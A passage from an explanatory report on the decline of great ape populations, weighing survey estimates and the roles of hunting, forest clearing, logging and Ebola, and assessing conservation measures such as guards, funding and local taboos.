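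A few African populations also declined only slightly or grew. In the Mafou area of Guinea's Haut Niger National Park, surveyors estimated 275 chimpanzees in 2001 and 288 in 2009. In the eastern part of a gorilla reserve at Punia, the number of Grauer's gorilla nests per kilometre fell by only 10% in 19 years. In the highlands of Kahuzi-Biega, half the gorillas died in the 1990s, but nests per kilometre rose by 47% between 2000 and 2014, which would put the population at about three-quarters of its earlier size. Mountain gorillas have also increased.

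| Population | Period | Method | Change | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | Kühl and colleagues: nests per km at 20 sites | −80%, about 6.5% a year* | Most sites in Côte d'Ivoire; significant declines at 12 of 20 |
| Grauer's gorillas | 1994–2015 | Plumptre and colleagues: nest counts and a map of probable range | −77%, about 7% a year* | Only 16 nest groups on recent transects |
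| Bornean orangutans | 1997–2015 | Santika and colleagues: nest counts and interviews | −25% in ten years, about 2.8% a year* | Depends on estimated detection rates |
| Western lowland gorillas | 2003–2013 | Strindberg and colleagues: model based on surveys at 59 sites | −2.7% a year | Extrapolates to unsurveyed forest |
| Chimpanzees, Greater Mahale | 2010–2020 | Carvalho, Stewart and colleagues: model based on nest counts | −2.41% a year | Effect of year not significant (p = 0.32) |
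| Tapanuli orangutans, Hopong | 2008–2015 | Nasution and colleagues: nest counts | 0.7 to 0.4 per km² | Only 43 and 37 nests on transects |
| Orangutans, interior of Sabah | 2002–2017 | Simon and colleagues: nest counts from helicopters | Stable | Greater coverage in the later survey |
| Bonobos | No figure | No reliable count of the whole range | Declining | Rate and total both uncertain |

\* Calculated from the total decline.

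### Large totals and steep declines

If a population of 361,900 western lowland gorillas fell by 2.7% a year, it would lose nearly 9,800 animals in the first year, more than twice Plumptre and colleagues' estimate of all the Grauer's gorillas left. The population would halve in about 25 years. One of IUCN's criteria for listing a species as Critically Endangered is a fall of 80% over three generations, which is about 60 years for gorillas. A decline of 2.7% a year comes to about 80% over that period.

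Published totals can also rise while the animals are disappearing. Santika and colleagues list the estimates that researchers made for Bornean orangutans in each period:

| Period | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 1,000–4,000 |
| 1971–1980 | 15,000–90,000 |
| 1981–1990 | 37,000–156,000 |
| 1991–2000 | 19,000–65,000 |
| 2001–2010 | 54,000–62,675 |
| 2011–2015 | more than 100,000 |

The early estimates were far too low. Read as a trend, the figures would mean that orangutans had multiplied at least 25-fold in half a century, which is impossible for an animal that gives birth every seven or eight years, especially while people are clearing its forest.

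The same thing happened with western chimpanzees. Kühl and colleagues used a total of about 35,000, but a later analysis raised this to 52,800. The new estimate drew on 58 sets of survey data from 2001 to 2016, three-quarters of them unpublished, according to WCS's *Sweeping Census Provides New Population Estimate For Western Chimpanzees*. The increase came from better data and does not mean the population recovered. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (Degrève, Erazo and colleagues, 2026), a study of hunting on Mount Nimba, still uses this total, so the current figure is based on surveys at least ten years old.

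Combining a total from one study with a trend from another is risky too. If 52,800 chimpanzees remained after an 80% decline, there would have been about 267,000 in 1990. Nobody at the time counted close to that many. The real number may have been that high, or the decline may have been smaller than 80%.

Estimates of the total chimpanzee population differ widely. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives 172,000 to 300,000, while the 2025 paper *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* gives fewer than 460,000, down from one to two million historically. The higher figure fits the subspecies totals in *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park*, which add up to between 380,000 and 458,000: 52,800 western chimpanzees, about 140,000 central, 181,000 to 256,000 eastern, and 6,000 to 9,000 in Nigeria and Cameroon. Eastern gorillas may number fewer than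 10,000, according to *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics*.

### Why numbers fell faster than range

Western chimpanzee numbers fell by about 80%, but their range shrank by only 20%, from 657,600 to 524,100 km². If both figures are right, their average density within the remaining range fell by about three-quarters. Similarly, the area Grauer's gorillas occupied in and around Kahuzi-Biega and Punia shrank by 29.5% after 1994, while their numbers in Kahuzi-Biega's lowlands fell by 87%.

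Suppose 100 forests hold 100 chimpanzees each. If farmers clear 80 of the forests, the chimpanzees lose 80% of their numbers and 80% of their range. If hunters instead kill 80 chimpanzees in every forest, the population falls by the same amount but the range does not shrink. A range that shrinks more slowly than the population therefore suggests that most of the losses happened in places where some apes survived.

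The way researchers draw range maps exaggerates the difference. Kühl and colleagues put a 100 km buffer around isolated chimpanzee records. A circle with that radius covers about 31,000 km², so one isolated group can keep a very large area on the map.

Carvalho, Stewart and colleagues tracked both vegetation and nests in Greater Mahale, which allows a finer comparison. Woodland shrank by 0.32% a year, but the chimpanzees living in it declined by 2.05% a year. Most of that decline must have had causes other than the outright loss of woodland, although smaller changes in the woodland's quality may have contributed.

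Range is therefore a poor warning sign. By 2014, western chimpanzees had lost four-fifths of their population but only one-fifth of their range, so losing the remaining apes would remove far more territory than the earlier losses did. Finding apes in a forest also does not show that the forest is a safe refuge, because the population may be stable or mostly gone.

The surveys show that the remaining apes tend to live away from people. At Lagoas de Cufada, where about 11,000 people live inside the park, chimpanzees built their nests an average of 4.1 km from settlements and 2.6 km from roads, further than expected by chance. But the dense forest they prefer for nesting is also far from settlements, so it is hard to tell whether they are choosing good trees or avoiding people. Plumptre and colleagues found that Grauer's gorillas lived mainly at high altitude, under dense tree cover and far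 from recent clearing. These three factors explained only 17% of the variation in their model, so distance from people is at best a rough guide to where gorillas survive.

Hunters can also be present in places that are hard to reach. On Mount Nimba, Degrève and colleagues found that chimpanzees mostly used steeper ground above 750 metres, where there was less human disturbance. But according to their models, chimpanzees and hunters were also most likely to encounter each other at high elevations.

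Most of the apes in the largest surveys live outside parks, including about 80% of the gorillas and chimpanzees in western equatorial Africa and most western chimpanzees. Formal land protection therefore cannot be the main reason so many are still alive, although laws and customs against killing apes may protect some of those outside parks. On Borneo, the share of orangutans in protected areas has grown, partly because governments have created new parks and partly because orangutans have disappeared from other land.

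## Population models and causes: hunting, clearing, logging and disease

Most of the orangutans that Borneo lost between 1999 and 2015 disappeared from forest that was still standing. Numbers fell fastest where people cleared the forest, but far more orangutans lived in forest that people logged selectively or left alone. Killing by people is the most likely cause of the losses there, although researchers inferred this largely by ruling out other explanations. In Africa, disease has also killed thousands of apes in uncleared forest.

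### Cleared land and standing forest

*Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans* (Voigt, Wich and colleagues, 2018) estimated that Borneo lost 148,500 orangutans in 16 years (95% interval 48,100 to 252,300). The researchers compiled ground and helicopter surveys that had recorded 36,555 nests. The average fell from 22.5 to 10.1 nests per kilometre over the period. They modelled how orangutan density depended on the year, the climate, the habitat and several measures of human pressure. They used the model to predict density across the whole range, including unsurveyed forest, and compared the predictions with satellite maps of land use.

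| Land | Share of its orangutans lost | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deforested or turned into plantations | 63–75% | about 9% |
| Primary and selectively logged forest | 49–56% | about 67% |
| Other land, such as regrowth and older plantations | no figure | about 24%* |

\* What remains after the other two rows.

An area can lose most of its animals and still add little to the total decline if few lived there to begin with. Suppose farmers clear a forest with 100 orangutans and 70 disappear, while another forest with 1,000 orangutans is left standing but loses 500. The cleared forest accounts for only 70 of the 570 missing animals. Until about 2005, companies on Borneo mostly planted on degraded land where orangutans were already scarce.

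The share due to clearing may be even smaller than 9%. Voigt and colleagues report that clearing accounts for 14,000 of the orangutans lost, but their shares for the three regions they studied add up to about 9,900, or 7% of the total.

The total is less certain than the proportion lost. Voigt and colleagues estimated that 40,700 orangutans lived in a single area of Indonesian Borneo, Western Schwaner, in 2015. CPSG's *Orangutan Population and Habitat Viability Assessment*, the report of a 2016 expert workshop, gives only 38,200 for the whole subspecies that lives in West and Central Kalimantan. The proportion is more certain because faster nest decay alone could explain the decline only if nests lasted half as long in 2015 as in 1999, and Voigt and colleagues found no sign of that.

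The split between cleared and standing forest is also open to doubt, because the model uses survey year as a predictor and so extends a decline in surveyed forests to forest that nobody surveyed. This may be why standing forest in all three regions appears to have lost about half its orangutans. In Sabah, the model's result conflicts with helicopter surveys by Simon and colleagues, who found the large interior populations stable over nearly the same years. Standing forest probably did account for most of Borneo's losses, but those losses varied more from place to place than the model implies.

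### The evidence for killing

Interviews in villages suggest that people killed an average of 2,256 orangutans a year in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Voigt and colleagues estimate that the region's primary and selectively logged forests lost 93,000 orangutans, about half their population, between 1999 and 2015. That population would have been roughly 186,000 in 1999 and shrunk by about 4% a year. Even if all the reported killings took place in standing forest, they would equal only 1.2% of the population per year at the start of the period and 2.4% at the end.

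The killings reported in interviews therefore account for only part of the estimated decline. Villagers may have under-reported killings, which are illegal, or the decline may have been smaller than estimated. The 95% interval for the loss in these forests runs from 26,500 to 162,300, and about 36,000 killings over 16 years would more than account for the lower figure.

Voigt and colleagues used interview results to map killing across the whole island, but the mapped values showed no significant relationship with orangutan density. The share of people with a taboo on hunting showed none either. Human population density did have a significant negative effect, and they think it may have captured the effect of killing better than their map did. That is plausible, but human density could equally reflect small farms, fires or other disturbance. Their main argument for killing as a cause is that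 nothing else seems able to explain such losses in apparently intact forest.

Marshall, Nardiyono and colleagues (2006), in *The blowgun is mightier than the chainsaw in determining population density*, tested the effect of hunting more directly. They counted nests and measured forest damage at 108 locations in East Kalimantan. Orangutan density was not significantly related to logging, which was fairly light in these forests, or to distance from the nearest village. But it was higher farther from villages where people were known to hunt orangutans.

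This separates hunting from the mere presence of people, which Voigt and colleagues could not do. It also fits the older pattern on Borneo, where orangutans survived near some communities and disappeared near others. But the survey covers only one region at one time, so it cannot show that orangutans were once common near the hunting villages. People may also have kept hunting orangutans where something else had already made them scarce.

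Hunting can affect apes even when hunters are after other animals. Degrève and colleagues spent a year mapping signs of people and chimpanzees on Mount Nimba in Guinea, in an area of about 30 km² where some 89 chimpanzees live. They recorded 818 signs of chimpanzees and 83 signs of hunting, such as snares, cartridge cases and camps. Hunters there mainly target smaller mammals, and both law and local custom forbid killing chimpanzees. But a snare set for another animal can maim a chimpanzee, and hunters from elsewhere may not share the custom.

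Degrève and colleagues used these records to predict where hunters and chimpanzees were likely to be, and found that the chimpanzees avoided people more strongly than the hunters did. The researchers did not measure deaths, births or changes in chimpanzee numbers, so their maps show where chimpanzees may be at risk but not whether hunting is reducing the population.

### How a viability model works

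A population viability model estimates how likely a population is to die out within a given time. The usual program for orangutans, Vortex, simulates each animal individually. Each year, every adult female has some chance of giving birth, and every animal has a chance of dying that depends on its age and sex. The program then removes the animals that hunters would take and lowers the number that the forest can support if people are clearing it. It repeats the simulation many times with different random results. If the population dies out in 30 of 100 runs, the estimated risk of extinction is 30%.

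Chance matters most in small populations. An unlucky year for births hardly changes the size of a population of 1,000 orangutans, but a population of 20 may have only five or six breeding females, and a fire or a run of male births can end it even without hunting.

At the 2016 workshop, 84 experts estimated the size of 55 orangutan populations and the threats to them. Only some populations had enough data for a model of their own. For one of the Bornean subspecies, CPSG inferred the removals each population could withstand from general models instead:

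| Current population | Number of orangutans | Outlook with yearly removals |
|---|---|---|
| Central Forest Range, Sabah | 5,320 | Good if below 1% |
| Kutai, East Kalimantan | 1,700 | Good if below 1% |
| Wehea-Lesan, East Kalimantan | 620 | Good if below 0.5% |
| Sepilok, Sabah | 200 | Moderate if below 0.5% |
| Beratus, East Kalimantan | 30 | Poor at any level |

These limits assume that roads and farms do not split the population. If they divided Kutai's 1,700 orangutans into a dozen isolated groups, each group would be too small to withstand removals that the whole population could survive.

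### Is the limit 1% or 3%?

Orangutan specialists often warn that killing 1% of adults a year leads to extinction, while archaeological work cites simulations in which an offtake of 2 to 3% is unsustainable. These claims are compatible, because 1% can be too much as well. How a population responds to killing depends on how fast it would grow without it.

Suppose a population of 1,000 apes has enough forest to grow by 1% a year if none are killed. Killing 1% a year cancels that growth. Killing 2% a year shrinks the population by a net 1% a year, leaving 1,000 × 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 366 apes, after a century.

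| Killed each year | Net change | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | −1% | 366 | 7 |
| 3% | −2% | 133 | none |

If the population has no spare growth because the forest is full or shrinking, killing an extra 1% can have the effect shown in the second row. The table also leaves out chance. A population that is steady on average still has bad years, and it cannot recover from them without spare growth. This helps explain why viability models give lower limits on losses than simple sums of births and deaths, which suggest that orangutans could lose up to four breeding females in every 100 each year.

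The damage from hunting also depends on which apes die. If hunters kill 2% of a population evenly, they kill 2% of its breeding females. If breeding females make up a quarter of the population and hunters kill only them, killing 0.5% of the population removes the same share of breeding females, and can do more damage because their infants usually die or end up as pets. Voigt and colleagues state the 1% limit for reproductive females, so it does not apply in the same way to a count of all the orangutans that hunters kill.

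A decline that "leads to extinction" can be very slow. An annual loss of 1% leaves more than a third of the animals alive after a century. CPSG's projections show the same delay for several populations on Sumatra. West Leuser had an estimated 5,920 orangutans, and its projected risk of extinction was 0.8% over 100 years but 100% over 500. Tripa Swamp had only 210, and its projected risk was already 100% over 100 years.

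These projections assume that people keep clearing forest and removing orangutans at the rates and for the periods that the experts expected. None of Sumatra's eight wild populations was viable over 500 years on those assumptions, but their prospects were good in model runs where both threats stopped. The projections are best read as a comparison between policies, because nobody can forecast hunting or forest loss five centuries ahead.

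### Logged forest and plantations

Logging and clearing have very different effects on orangutans. Selective loggers take the valuable trees and leave the rest, while a plantation company removes the whole forest. Wich, Gaveau and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species*, mapped the range of the Bornean orangutan and compared it with official land uses:

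| Land use | Share of the orangutans' range |
|---|---|
| Protected areas | 22% |
| Logging concessions in natural forest | 29% |
| Oil palm concessions | 19% |
| Tree plantation concessions | 6% |
| Land outside all of these | 24% |

Companies had not yet planted most of the land in the plantation concessions. If all the forest outside protected areas and logging concessions disappeared, orangutans would lose 49% of their range. The map shows the orangutans' range but not their numbers, and Wich and colleagues had no data on hunting intensity. Forest in a logging concession may therefore hold fewer orangutans than it could support.

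Well-run logging concessions can keep many orangutans. *Aerial surveys give new estimates for orangutans in Sabah, Malaysia* (Ancrenaz, Gimenez and colleagues, 2005) reports that more than 60% of Sabah's orangutans live outside protected areas, in forest that companies have logged several times. It also reports higher densities where logging had ended long ago or was sustainable than where companies used conventional methods. Hunting pressure was low in all of these forests, so they are a fairly good test of the effects of logging itself.

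The forest reserves of Ulu Segama Malua, in eastern Sabah, may show how much logging orangutans can tolerate. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* estimates that about 2,580 orangutans lived there in 2007. Surveyors on the ground found an average of 2.23 orangutans per square kilometre in degraded forest and 1.36 in severely degraded forest. One group of orangutans fell sharply in number after loggers rapidly removed more than 100 cubic metres of timber per hectare. Elsewhere, orangutans moved away from active logging into quieter forest, sometimes on high ground, and returned as the trees grew back.

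High orangutan densities in damaged forest can be misleading. In North Ulu Segama, a strip of land between oil palm and a river, ground surveyors found 2.72 orangutans per square kilometre, more than in most of the better forest nearby. But they walked only through the remaining trees, and helicopter surveys that also covered the bare land gave 1.52. Displaced animals may have crowded into the remaining trees. Crowding could also explain why Voigt and colleagues found slightly more orangutans near recent deforestation, a result they did not take to mean that clearing helps.

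For *Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* (2019), Seaman, Bernard and colleagues surveyed 44 transects in another part of Sabah in 2017. They found 2.32 orangutans per square kilometre in recovering logged forest and 2.35 in patches left after salvage logging, in which companies remove every tree they can sell. Forest remnants inside oil palm estates had 0.82 per square kilometre.

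The difference between the first two figures is negligible, but the salvage logging had ended only about a year earlier. An orangutan can live for decades after its forest becomes too poor to raise young in, so counts may stay high for years before they fall. The figure for the estates covers only their patches of forest and riverside strips. An estate that is nine-tenths oil palm would have far fewer orangutans per square kilometre overall. Seaman and colleagues used a nest decay time from another site, so the comparison between habitats is more reliable than the densities.

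### Roads, farms and hunters

A logging road can reduce an ape population more than the logging does, because it lets people hunt in forest that was previously too far away. Suppose a company clears a tenth of a forest that holds 1,000 orangutans, and 100 disappear. If hunters then use the road and cause a net loss of 2% a year, about 490 remain after 30 years. An estimate based only on forest loss would put the decline at 10%, when the population had fallen by about half. Most of the losses would have happened in standing forest, much as they did on Borneo, but few of those would have happened without the road.

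Farms also bring people and orangutans into conflict. As the forest shrinks, the remaining orangutans crowd into fragments next to the crops, and more people settle nearby. *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* describes such conflicts as common along the edge of new farmland. Wich and colleagues report that about half of the known orangutan hunting cases on Borneo occurred in or near plantations.

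Poverty can strengthen the effect of forest clearing on the killing of orangutans. Santika and colleagues cite interview surveys in which killings over conflict between people and orangutans became more common near newly converted forest. Villagers were also more inclined to hunt orangutans for meat where forest cover had shrunk and farmland had expanded but farming brought in less money. In such villages, clearing would be one of the causes of hunting.

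Statistics on the separate causes of decline are hard to interpret. On Sumatra, orangutan numbers fell by 19.5% between 2011 and 2023, or about 1.8% a year, according to Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026). Forest loss explained about three-quarters of the variation in decline among 11 populations, but this doesn't mean it caused three-quarters of the deaths. If three populations of equal size lost 5%, 15% and 25% of their orangutans to clearing, and each lost a further 10% to hunting, forest loss would explain all the variation between them, yet hunting would account for 40% of the animals lost.

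Forest loss was still the strongest predictor on Sumatra, and there is no reason to think the causes matter equally on both islands. But several populations declined much faster than their habitat, and the overall decline continued even though yearly forest loss was about 32% lower in 2017–2023 than in 2011–2016. Hunting could explain both findings, as could a delayed response to earlier clearing, since orangutans live so long.

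In Africa, roads and hunting reinforced each other on a larger scale. In *Catastrophic ape decline in western equatorial Africa*, Walsh, Abernethy and colleagues (2003) estimated that Gabon lost more than half of its gorillas and chimpanzees between 1983 and 2000, although most of its forest was still standing. They blamed commercial hunting, which had spread with mechanised logging.

### Ebola

Walsh and colleagues also warned that Ebola, a virus often fatal to people and apes, had come to rival hunting as a threat. Bermejo and colleagues had been following gorillas for years at Lossi, a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. In *Ebola Outbreak Killed 5000 Gorillas* (2006), they report that 130 of the 143 gorillas in their study groups disappeared between October 2002 and January 2003. The estimate of 5,000 deaths covers a larger area and is less certain than the losses in the study groups.

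Neither clearing nor hunting can explain deaths on this scale within a few months. Neighbouring groups began to die one after another, at intervals roughly as long as the disease takes to run its course, which suggests that gorillas infected each other. If so, a dense population in remote forest could be especially vulnerable, and its distance from hunters would not protect it.

Hunting still affects how a population recovers from an epidemic. A population reduced to a tenth of its size would need about 78 years, or roughly four gorilla generations, to recover if it grew by 3% a year. Hunting that removed 3% of the population each year would cancel that growth. Hunters who kill few apes could therefore keep numbers low long after an epidemic.

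Voigt and colleagues favour killing as the explanation for Borneo's orangutan losses partly because no epidemic is known among wild orangutans. But researchers could easily miss an outbreak in forest they survey once in ten years.

### How much of the loss was deliberate?

In Kalimantan, killing may account for roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the estimated orangutan loss. The lower figure assumes that the interviews captured every killing, which would mean people killed about 36,000 orangutans in 16 years. The higher figure assumes that killing explains the whole decline in primary and selectively logged forest. The true share could lie outside this range, because the estimates of population loss are so uncertain and because when hunters kill a breeding female, the population also loses her future young. On Sumatra, the side effects of clearing seem to have mattered more. In the parts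 of central Africa that Ebola reached, the disease killed many apes, and nobody had intended those deaths or could easily have prevented them.

People who killed orangutans usually did so deliberately, but few were trying to wipe them out. People kill several thousand orangutans on Borneo each year and eat about half of them, according to research that Simon and colleagues cite. Others are killed because they frighten someone or eat a farmer's crop. Erik Meijaard, one of Voigt's co-authors, told CIFOR (2018), a forestry research centre, that most of the hunters he and his colleagues spoke to were looking for wild pig and deer, but might shoot an orangutan if they came across one and had caught nothing else. Hunters who live mainly on pigs can keep going into a forest long after orangutans have become too rare to be worth looking for, and may kill the last ones by chance.

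## Where protection worked: guards, money and taboos

Mountain gorillas live in two small forests surrounded by some of the world's densest rural settlement. Their numbers have risen since the 1980s because people have guarded many of them every day and treated them when they fell ill. Most other apes have had far less protection. Guards and customs against hunting have helped some of them survive, but more than a billion dollars spent on orangutans only slowed their decline.

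### The mountain gorilla's recovery

In 1971, the first complete census of the Virunga volcanoes found 275 gorillas. Ten years later there were 254 (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011, *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*). People there do not traditionally eat gorillas, but they were destroying the habitat. Snares set for antelope also caught gorillas, and poachers killed adults to take infants for the pet trade.

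In the 1980s, park authorities and conservation groups increased law enforcement, started a veterinary programme and opened some gorilla groups to tourists. The population has grown since. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns*, a study of the gorillas' parasites, gives a population estimate for 2015–16.

| Census | Virunga volcanoes | Bwindi, Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | |
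| 1989 | 320 | |
| 2003 | 380 | |
| 2015–16 | 639–669 | |
| 2018 | | 459 |

The Bwindi population started to grow later. *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* reports little or no growth there before 2009 and increases in the 2011 and 2018 censuses.

A new census has just finished, but the final results are not yet out. Joward Baluku, a Ugandan wildlife official, said preliminary data show a further increase, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). The usual total of 1,063 mountain gorillas still comes from the counts of 2015 and 2018. That total includes only 604 in the Virunga volcanoes, fewer than the estimate in the table, so it is probably slightly too low.

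Some reports exaggerate the recovery. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) presents the old total as a new increase, up from about 300 in 1990. But the Virunga volcanoes alone had 320 gorillas in 1989, so that figure can't include both forests. Rhein-Zeitung's *Zahl der Berggorillas in Zentral- und Ostafrika gewachsen* (2026) puts the low point at just under 620, in the 1980s. If so, the population has since grown by about 70%, rather than multiplying by three and a half as allAfrica's figures imply.

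### Two levels of care in one forest

Robbins and colleagues compared two sets of gorillas that lived on the Virunga volcanoes between 1967 and 2008. Some groups were habituated, meaning that repeated harmless contact had taught them to tolerate people nearby. Each of these groups eventually had its own staff, who stayed with it during the day, and vets treated animals with life-threatening injuries or illnesses. The other groups had only the parks' general protection, including patrols that removed more than 1,500 snares a year.

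The habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, after allowing for animals that joined or left these groups. The unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year. At those rates, the habituated population would double in about 17 years, and the unhabituated one would lose a quarter of its animals in 41 years. The habituated gorillas also did better in all five periods between censuses.

Vets treated habituated gorillas 112 times for snare wounds, respiratory disease and other problems. If every treated animal had died, the growth rate would have been 2.2%. Veterinary care therefore explains at most 1.9 percentage points, or 40%, of the 4.8-point difference in growth rate between the two sets of gorillas. The true share is probably lower, because some of the animals would have recovered on their own.

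Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to better protection from poachers, a conclusion they reached by elimination. Females in larger groups or in areas with less food did not breed significantly worse, and simulations showed that chance could account for only a small part of the difference. For killing alone to explain the rest of the gap, people would have had to kill about 3.4% of the unhabituated gorillas each year, compared with 0.5% of the habituated ones. That is possible in a forest with so many snares, but the researchers could not check it because they had no records of births and deaths in the unhabituated groups.

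The choice of groups was not random either, and later researchers suggest that vegetation may also affect how fast gorilla numbers grow in different parts of the volcanoes. Even so, this is the best evidence that direct protection works. Both sets of gorillas lived in the same forest through the same wars, with up to 820 people per square kilometre around them, so remoteness cannot explain the difference. The later growth, between 2003 and 2016, also came almost entirely from habituated groups.

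Ordinary protection had less encouraging results. The Virunga parks had more than 50 field staff per 100 km², over 20 times the global average, and the gorillas without daily guards still declined slightly. Robbins and colleagues think the decline would have been much faster without the patrols. That staffing level meant at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas. Plumptre and colleagues thought Grauer's gorillas probably lived across 19,700 km², where the same staffing density would require nearly 10,000 people.

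### Guards in other African forests

*Lack of conservation effort rapidly increases African great ape extinction risk* (Tranquilli, Abedi-Lartey and colleagues, 2012) compared 109 parks, reserves and other managed areas in 16 countries. All had apes at the start of the study period (1990 to 2009). In 14 areas, the most recent survey found no trace of apes. The researchers calculated the share of years in which each area had guards, tourism, a research station or support from a conservation organisation.

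Apes were more likely to survive in areas that had guards, conservation organisations, tourism or research for more of the time. The presence of guards and conservation organisations predicted survival clearly better than tourism or research did. Apes were less likely to survive where more people lived nearby. The number of years since an area was officially created made no detectable difference, so legal status seems to have done little without people to enforce it.

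The study cannot cleanly separate the effects of the four kinds of effort, because they often occurred together. A park with guards often had a conservation organisation as well, and each may have helped attract or keep the other. Fourteen losses are also few for a model with seven predictors, especially since all were in Ghana, Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. The researchers recorded only whether apes were present, so a park that lost nine-tenths of its chimpanzees would still count as a success.

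Some of the effort may have followed the apes' survival rather than caused it. Once the apes are gone, tour companies have no reason to bring visitors to see them, and a conservation organisation may leave. This is less likely to be true of guards, because governments also employ them to protect timber and water. Tranquilli and colleagues think their study understates what good guards can do, because they had no data on training, equipment or pay.

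*Protected Areas in Tropical Africa* examined 90 protected areas and found that threats were lower where guards had been present longer. *Primates in peril*, a review of primate conservation, reports that the presence of guards was one of the best predictors of gorilla and chimpanzee density in western equatorial Africa. But intact forest and low human pressure were also important there, and protected areas usually have both.

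The location of parks makes such comparisons harder to interpret. *Primates in peril* notes that protected areas around the world tend to be on low-value land that few people want to convert. Suppose a government creates ten parks on steep slopes and leaves ten lowland forests to farmers. If apes survive only on the slopes, the parks will look effective even if nobody would have farmed there. Tranquilli and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing managed areas with one another and allowing for nearby human population. But their model had no direct measure of how hard an area was to reach or how well crops would grow there.

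### A billion dollars for orangutans

*Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (Santika, Sherman and colleagues, 2022) puts total spending on orangutan conservation by governments, companies, communities and conservation organisations between 2000 and 2019 at $870 million, or $1.16 billion after adjusting for inflation. It covers Sumatra, Kalimantan and Sabah, but not Sarawak.

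Over roughly the same period, the average probability of finding orangutans across their range fell by about 20%. The researchers combined surveys with data on where conservation projects had operated, then used a model to estimate how much further that probability would have fallen without each type of project.

| | Kalimantan | Sabah | Sumatra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending per km² of habitat | $85 | $676 | $272 |
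| Orangutans per 25 km², start and end | 17.4 and 13.8 | 13.9 and 11.4 | 10.3 and 8.7 |
| Benefit of habitat protection | 13% | 8.7% | 16% |
| Benefit of patrols | 3.6% | 12% | 12% |
| Best return per dollar | Habitat protection | Public outreach | Patrols |

The benefits are the average improvement in the probability of finding orangutans in a 5-by-5-km square over five years, compared with the same square without the measure. Public outreach, including education and training, also improved the probability by 7.4% in Sabah.

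Land and labour costs help explain why the best use of money differs between regions. Protecting habitat was cheap in Kalimantan, where companies were clearing forest quickly. On Sumatra, habitat protection brought the largest benefit but cost nearly three times as much per square kilometre, so patrols gave a better return. In Sabah, the government protected much of its own land at little direct cost. Protected areas grew from 12% to nearly 30% of the state, and by 2020 they contained more than 70% of its orangutans.

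The evidence that orangutans continued to decline is stronger than the evidence that spending slowed the decline. Santika and colleagues could not observe how orangutans would have fared without the projects. They mainly used distance from a project as a proxy for its effect, and where several projects overlapped, their model treated them as equally important. If conservationists chose forests where orangutans already had good prospects, the model could overestimate the projects' effect. Sabah spent eight times as much per square kilometre as Kalimantan, yet estimated orangutan density fell by 18% in Sabah, compared with 21% in Kalimantan. Greater spending does not guarantee a much better result, although Sabah might have done worse without it.

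Erik Meijaard, one of the researchers, said that people had invested a billion dollars and still lost 100,000 orangutans, according to Orangutan Republik's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save?* (2022). That loss doesn't fit a decline of 20%, which would imply a starting population of 500,000, far more than surveys suggest. It matches the model by Voigt and colleagues, in which the population fell much more steeply over nearly the same years. In both models, the decline did not stop.

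Conservationists also rescue orangutans from farms and release them elsewhere. In Kalimantan, yearly spending on this work rose from $0.7 million in 2000 to $2.8 million in 2019, and the work cost more per square kilometre than any other measure. Many of the animals die, and Santika and colleagues say the overall success of moving them is unknown. Julie Sherman, another of the researchers, said in the University of Kent's *One billion dollars insufficient to halt orangutan decline* (2022) that protecting orangutans where they live is much more cost-effective.

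In the Democratic Republic of Congo, it took about ten years of care and monitoring to replace one gorilla that wildlife traffickers had removed. Lulingu, a Grauer's gorilla, reached a sanctuary in 2016, at 18 months old, after officials and vets took her from them. She later returned to the wild and is now raising an infant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reintroduced Grauer's gorilla is raising baby in Central African national park* (2026).

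### Customs against eating or killing apes

Custom can protect apes where there are no guards. In the Kinabatangan floodplain of Sabah, local people traditionally hunt deer but not orangutans. In *The Costs of Exclusion*, Ancrenaz, Dabek and O'Neil (2007) report that about 1,100 orangutans lived there in the 2000s, in small patches of damaged forest among oil palm plantations. They attribute the survival of so much wildlife in such poor forest to the absence of hunting.

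Custom can keep villagers from shooting orangutans, but it doesn't stop a plantation company from clearing the trees they live in. On the same floodplain, logging and farming had destroyed more than 80% of the original forest, and the orangutans' DNA points to a severe decline.

Religion seems to have a similar effect in parts of Borneo. Islam forbids eating apes, and interview research cited in an earlier study by Santika and colleagues found that villages with a larger share of Muslims were less inclined to hunt orangutans for meat. This may save some orangutans, but a ban on eating them gives farmers no reason to spare those that eat their crops. Voigt and colleagues found no effect of taboos across the island, but they had to estimate taboos for places without interviews, so they could have missed a local effect.

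Western chimpanzees survive on Mount Nimba, where a local taboo protects them. This suggests that the taboo helps, but the chimpanzees may have survived for other reasons. A proper test would compare chimpanzee numbers near villages with and without such a taboo, in forest of similar quality and at similar distances from roads.

Differences in what people eat may also have widened the gap between the two subspecies of eastern gorilla. People do not traditionally eat mountain gorillas, but hunters have killed many Grauer's gorillas for food, according to Mongabay's *African great ape bushmeat crisis intensifies; few solutions in sight* (2017). Because mountain gorillas had both more guards and less demand for their meat, comparing the two subspecies cannot show how much each factor contributed.

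Customs can also disappear. In Papua New Guinea, which has no apes, Ancrenaz and colleagues describe communities that traditionally left some forest untouched because it was taboo, until missionaries curtailed the practice. Landowners later revived the idea in a conservation area, partly because animals bred there and spread into their hunting grounds.

### The people who bore the cost

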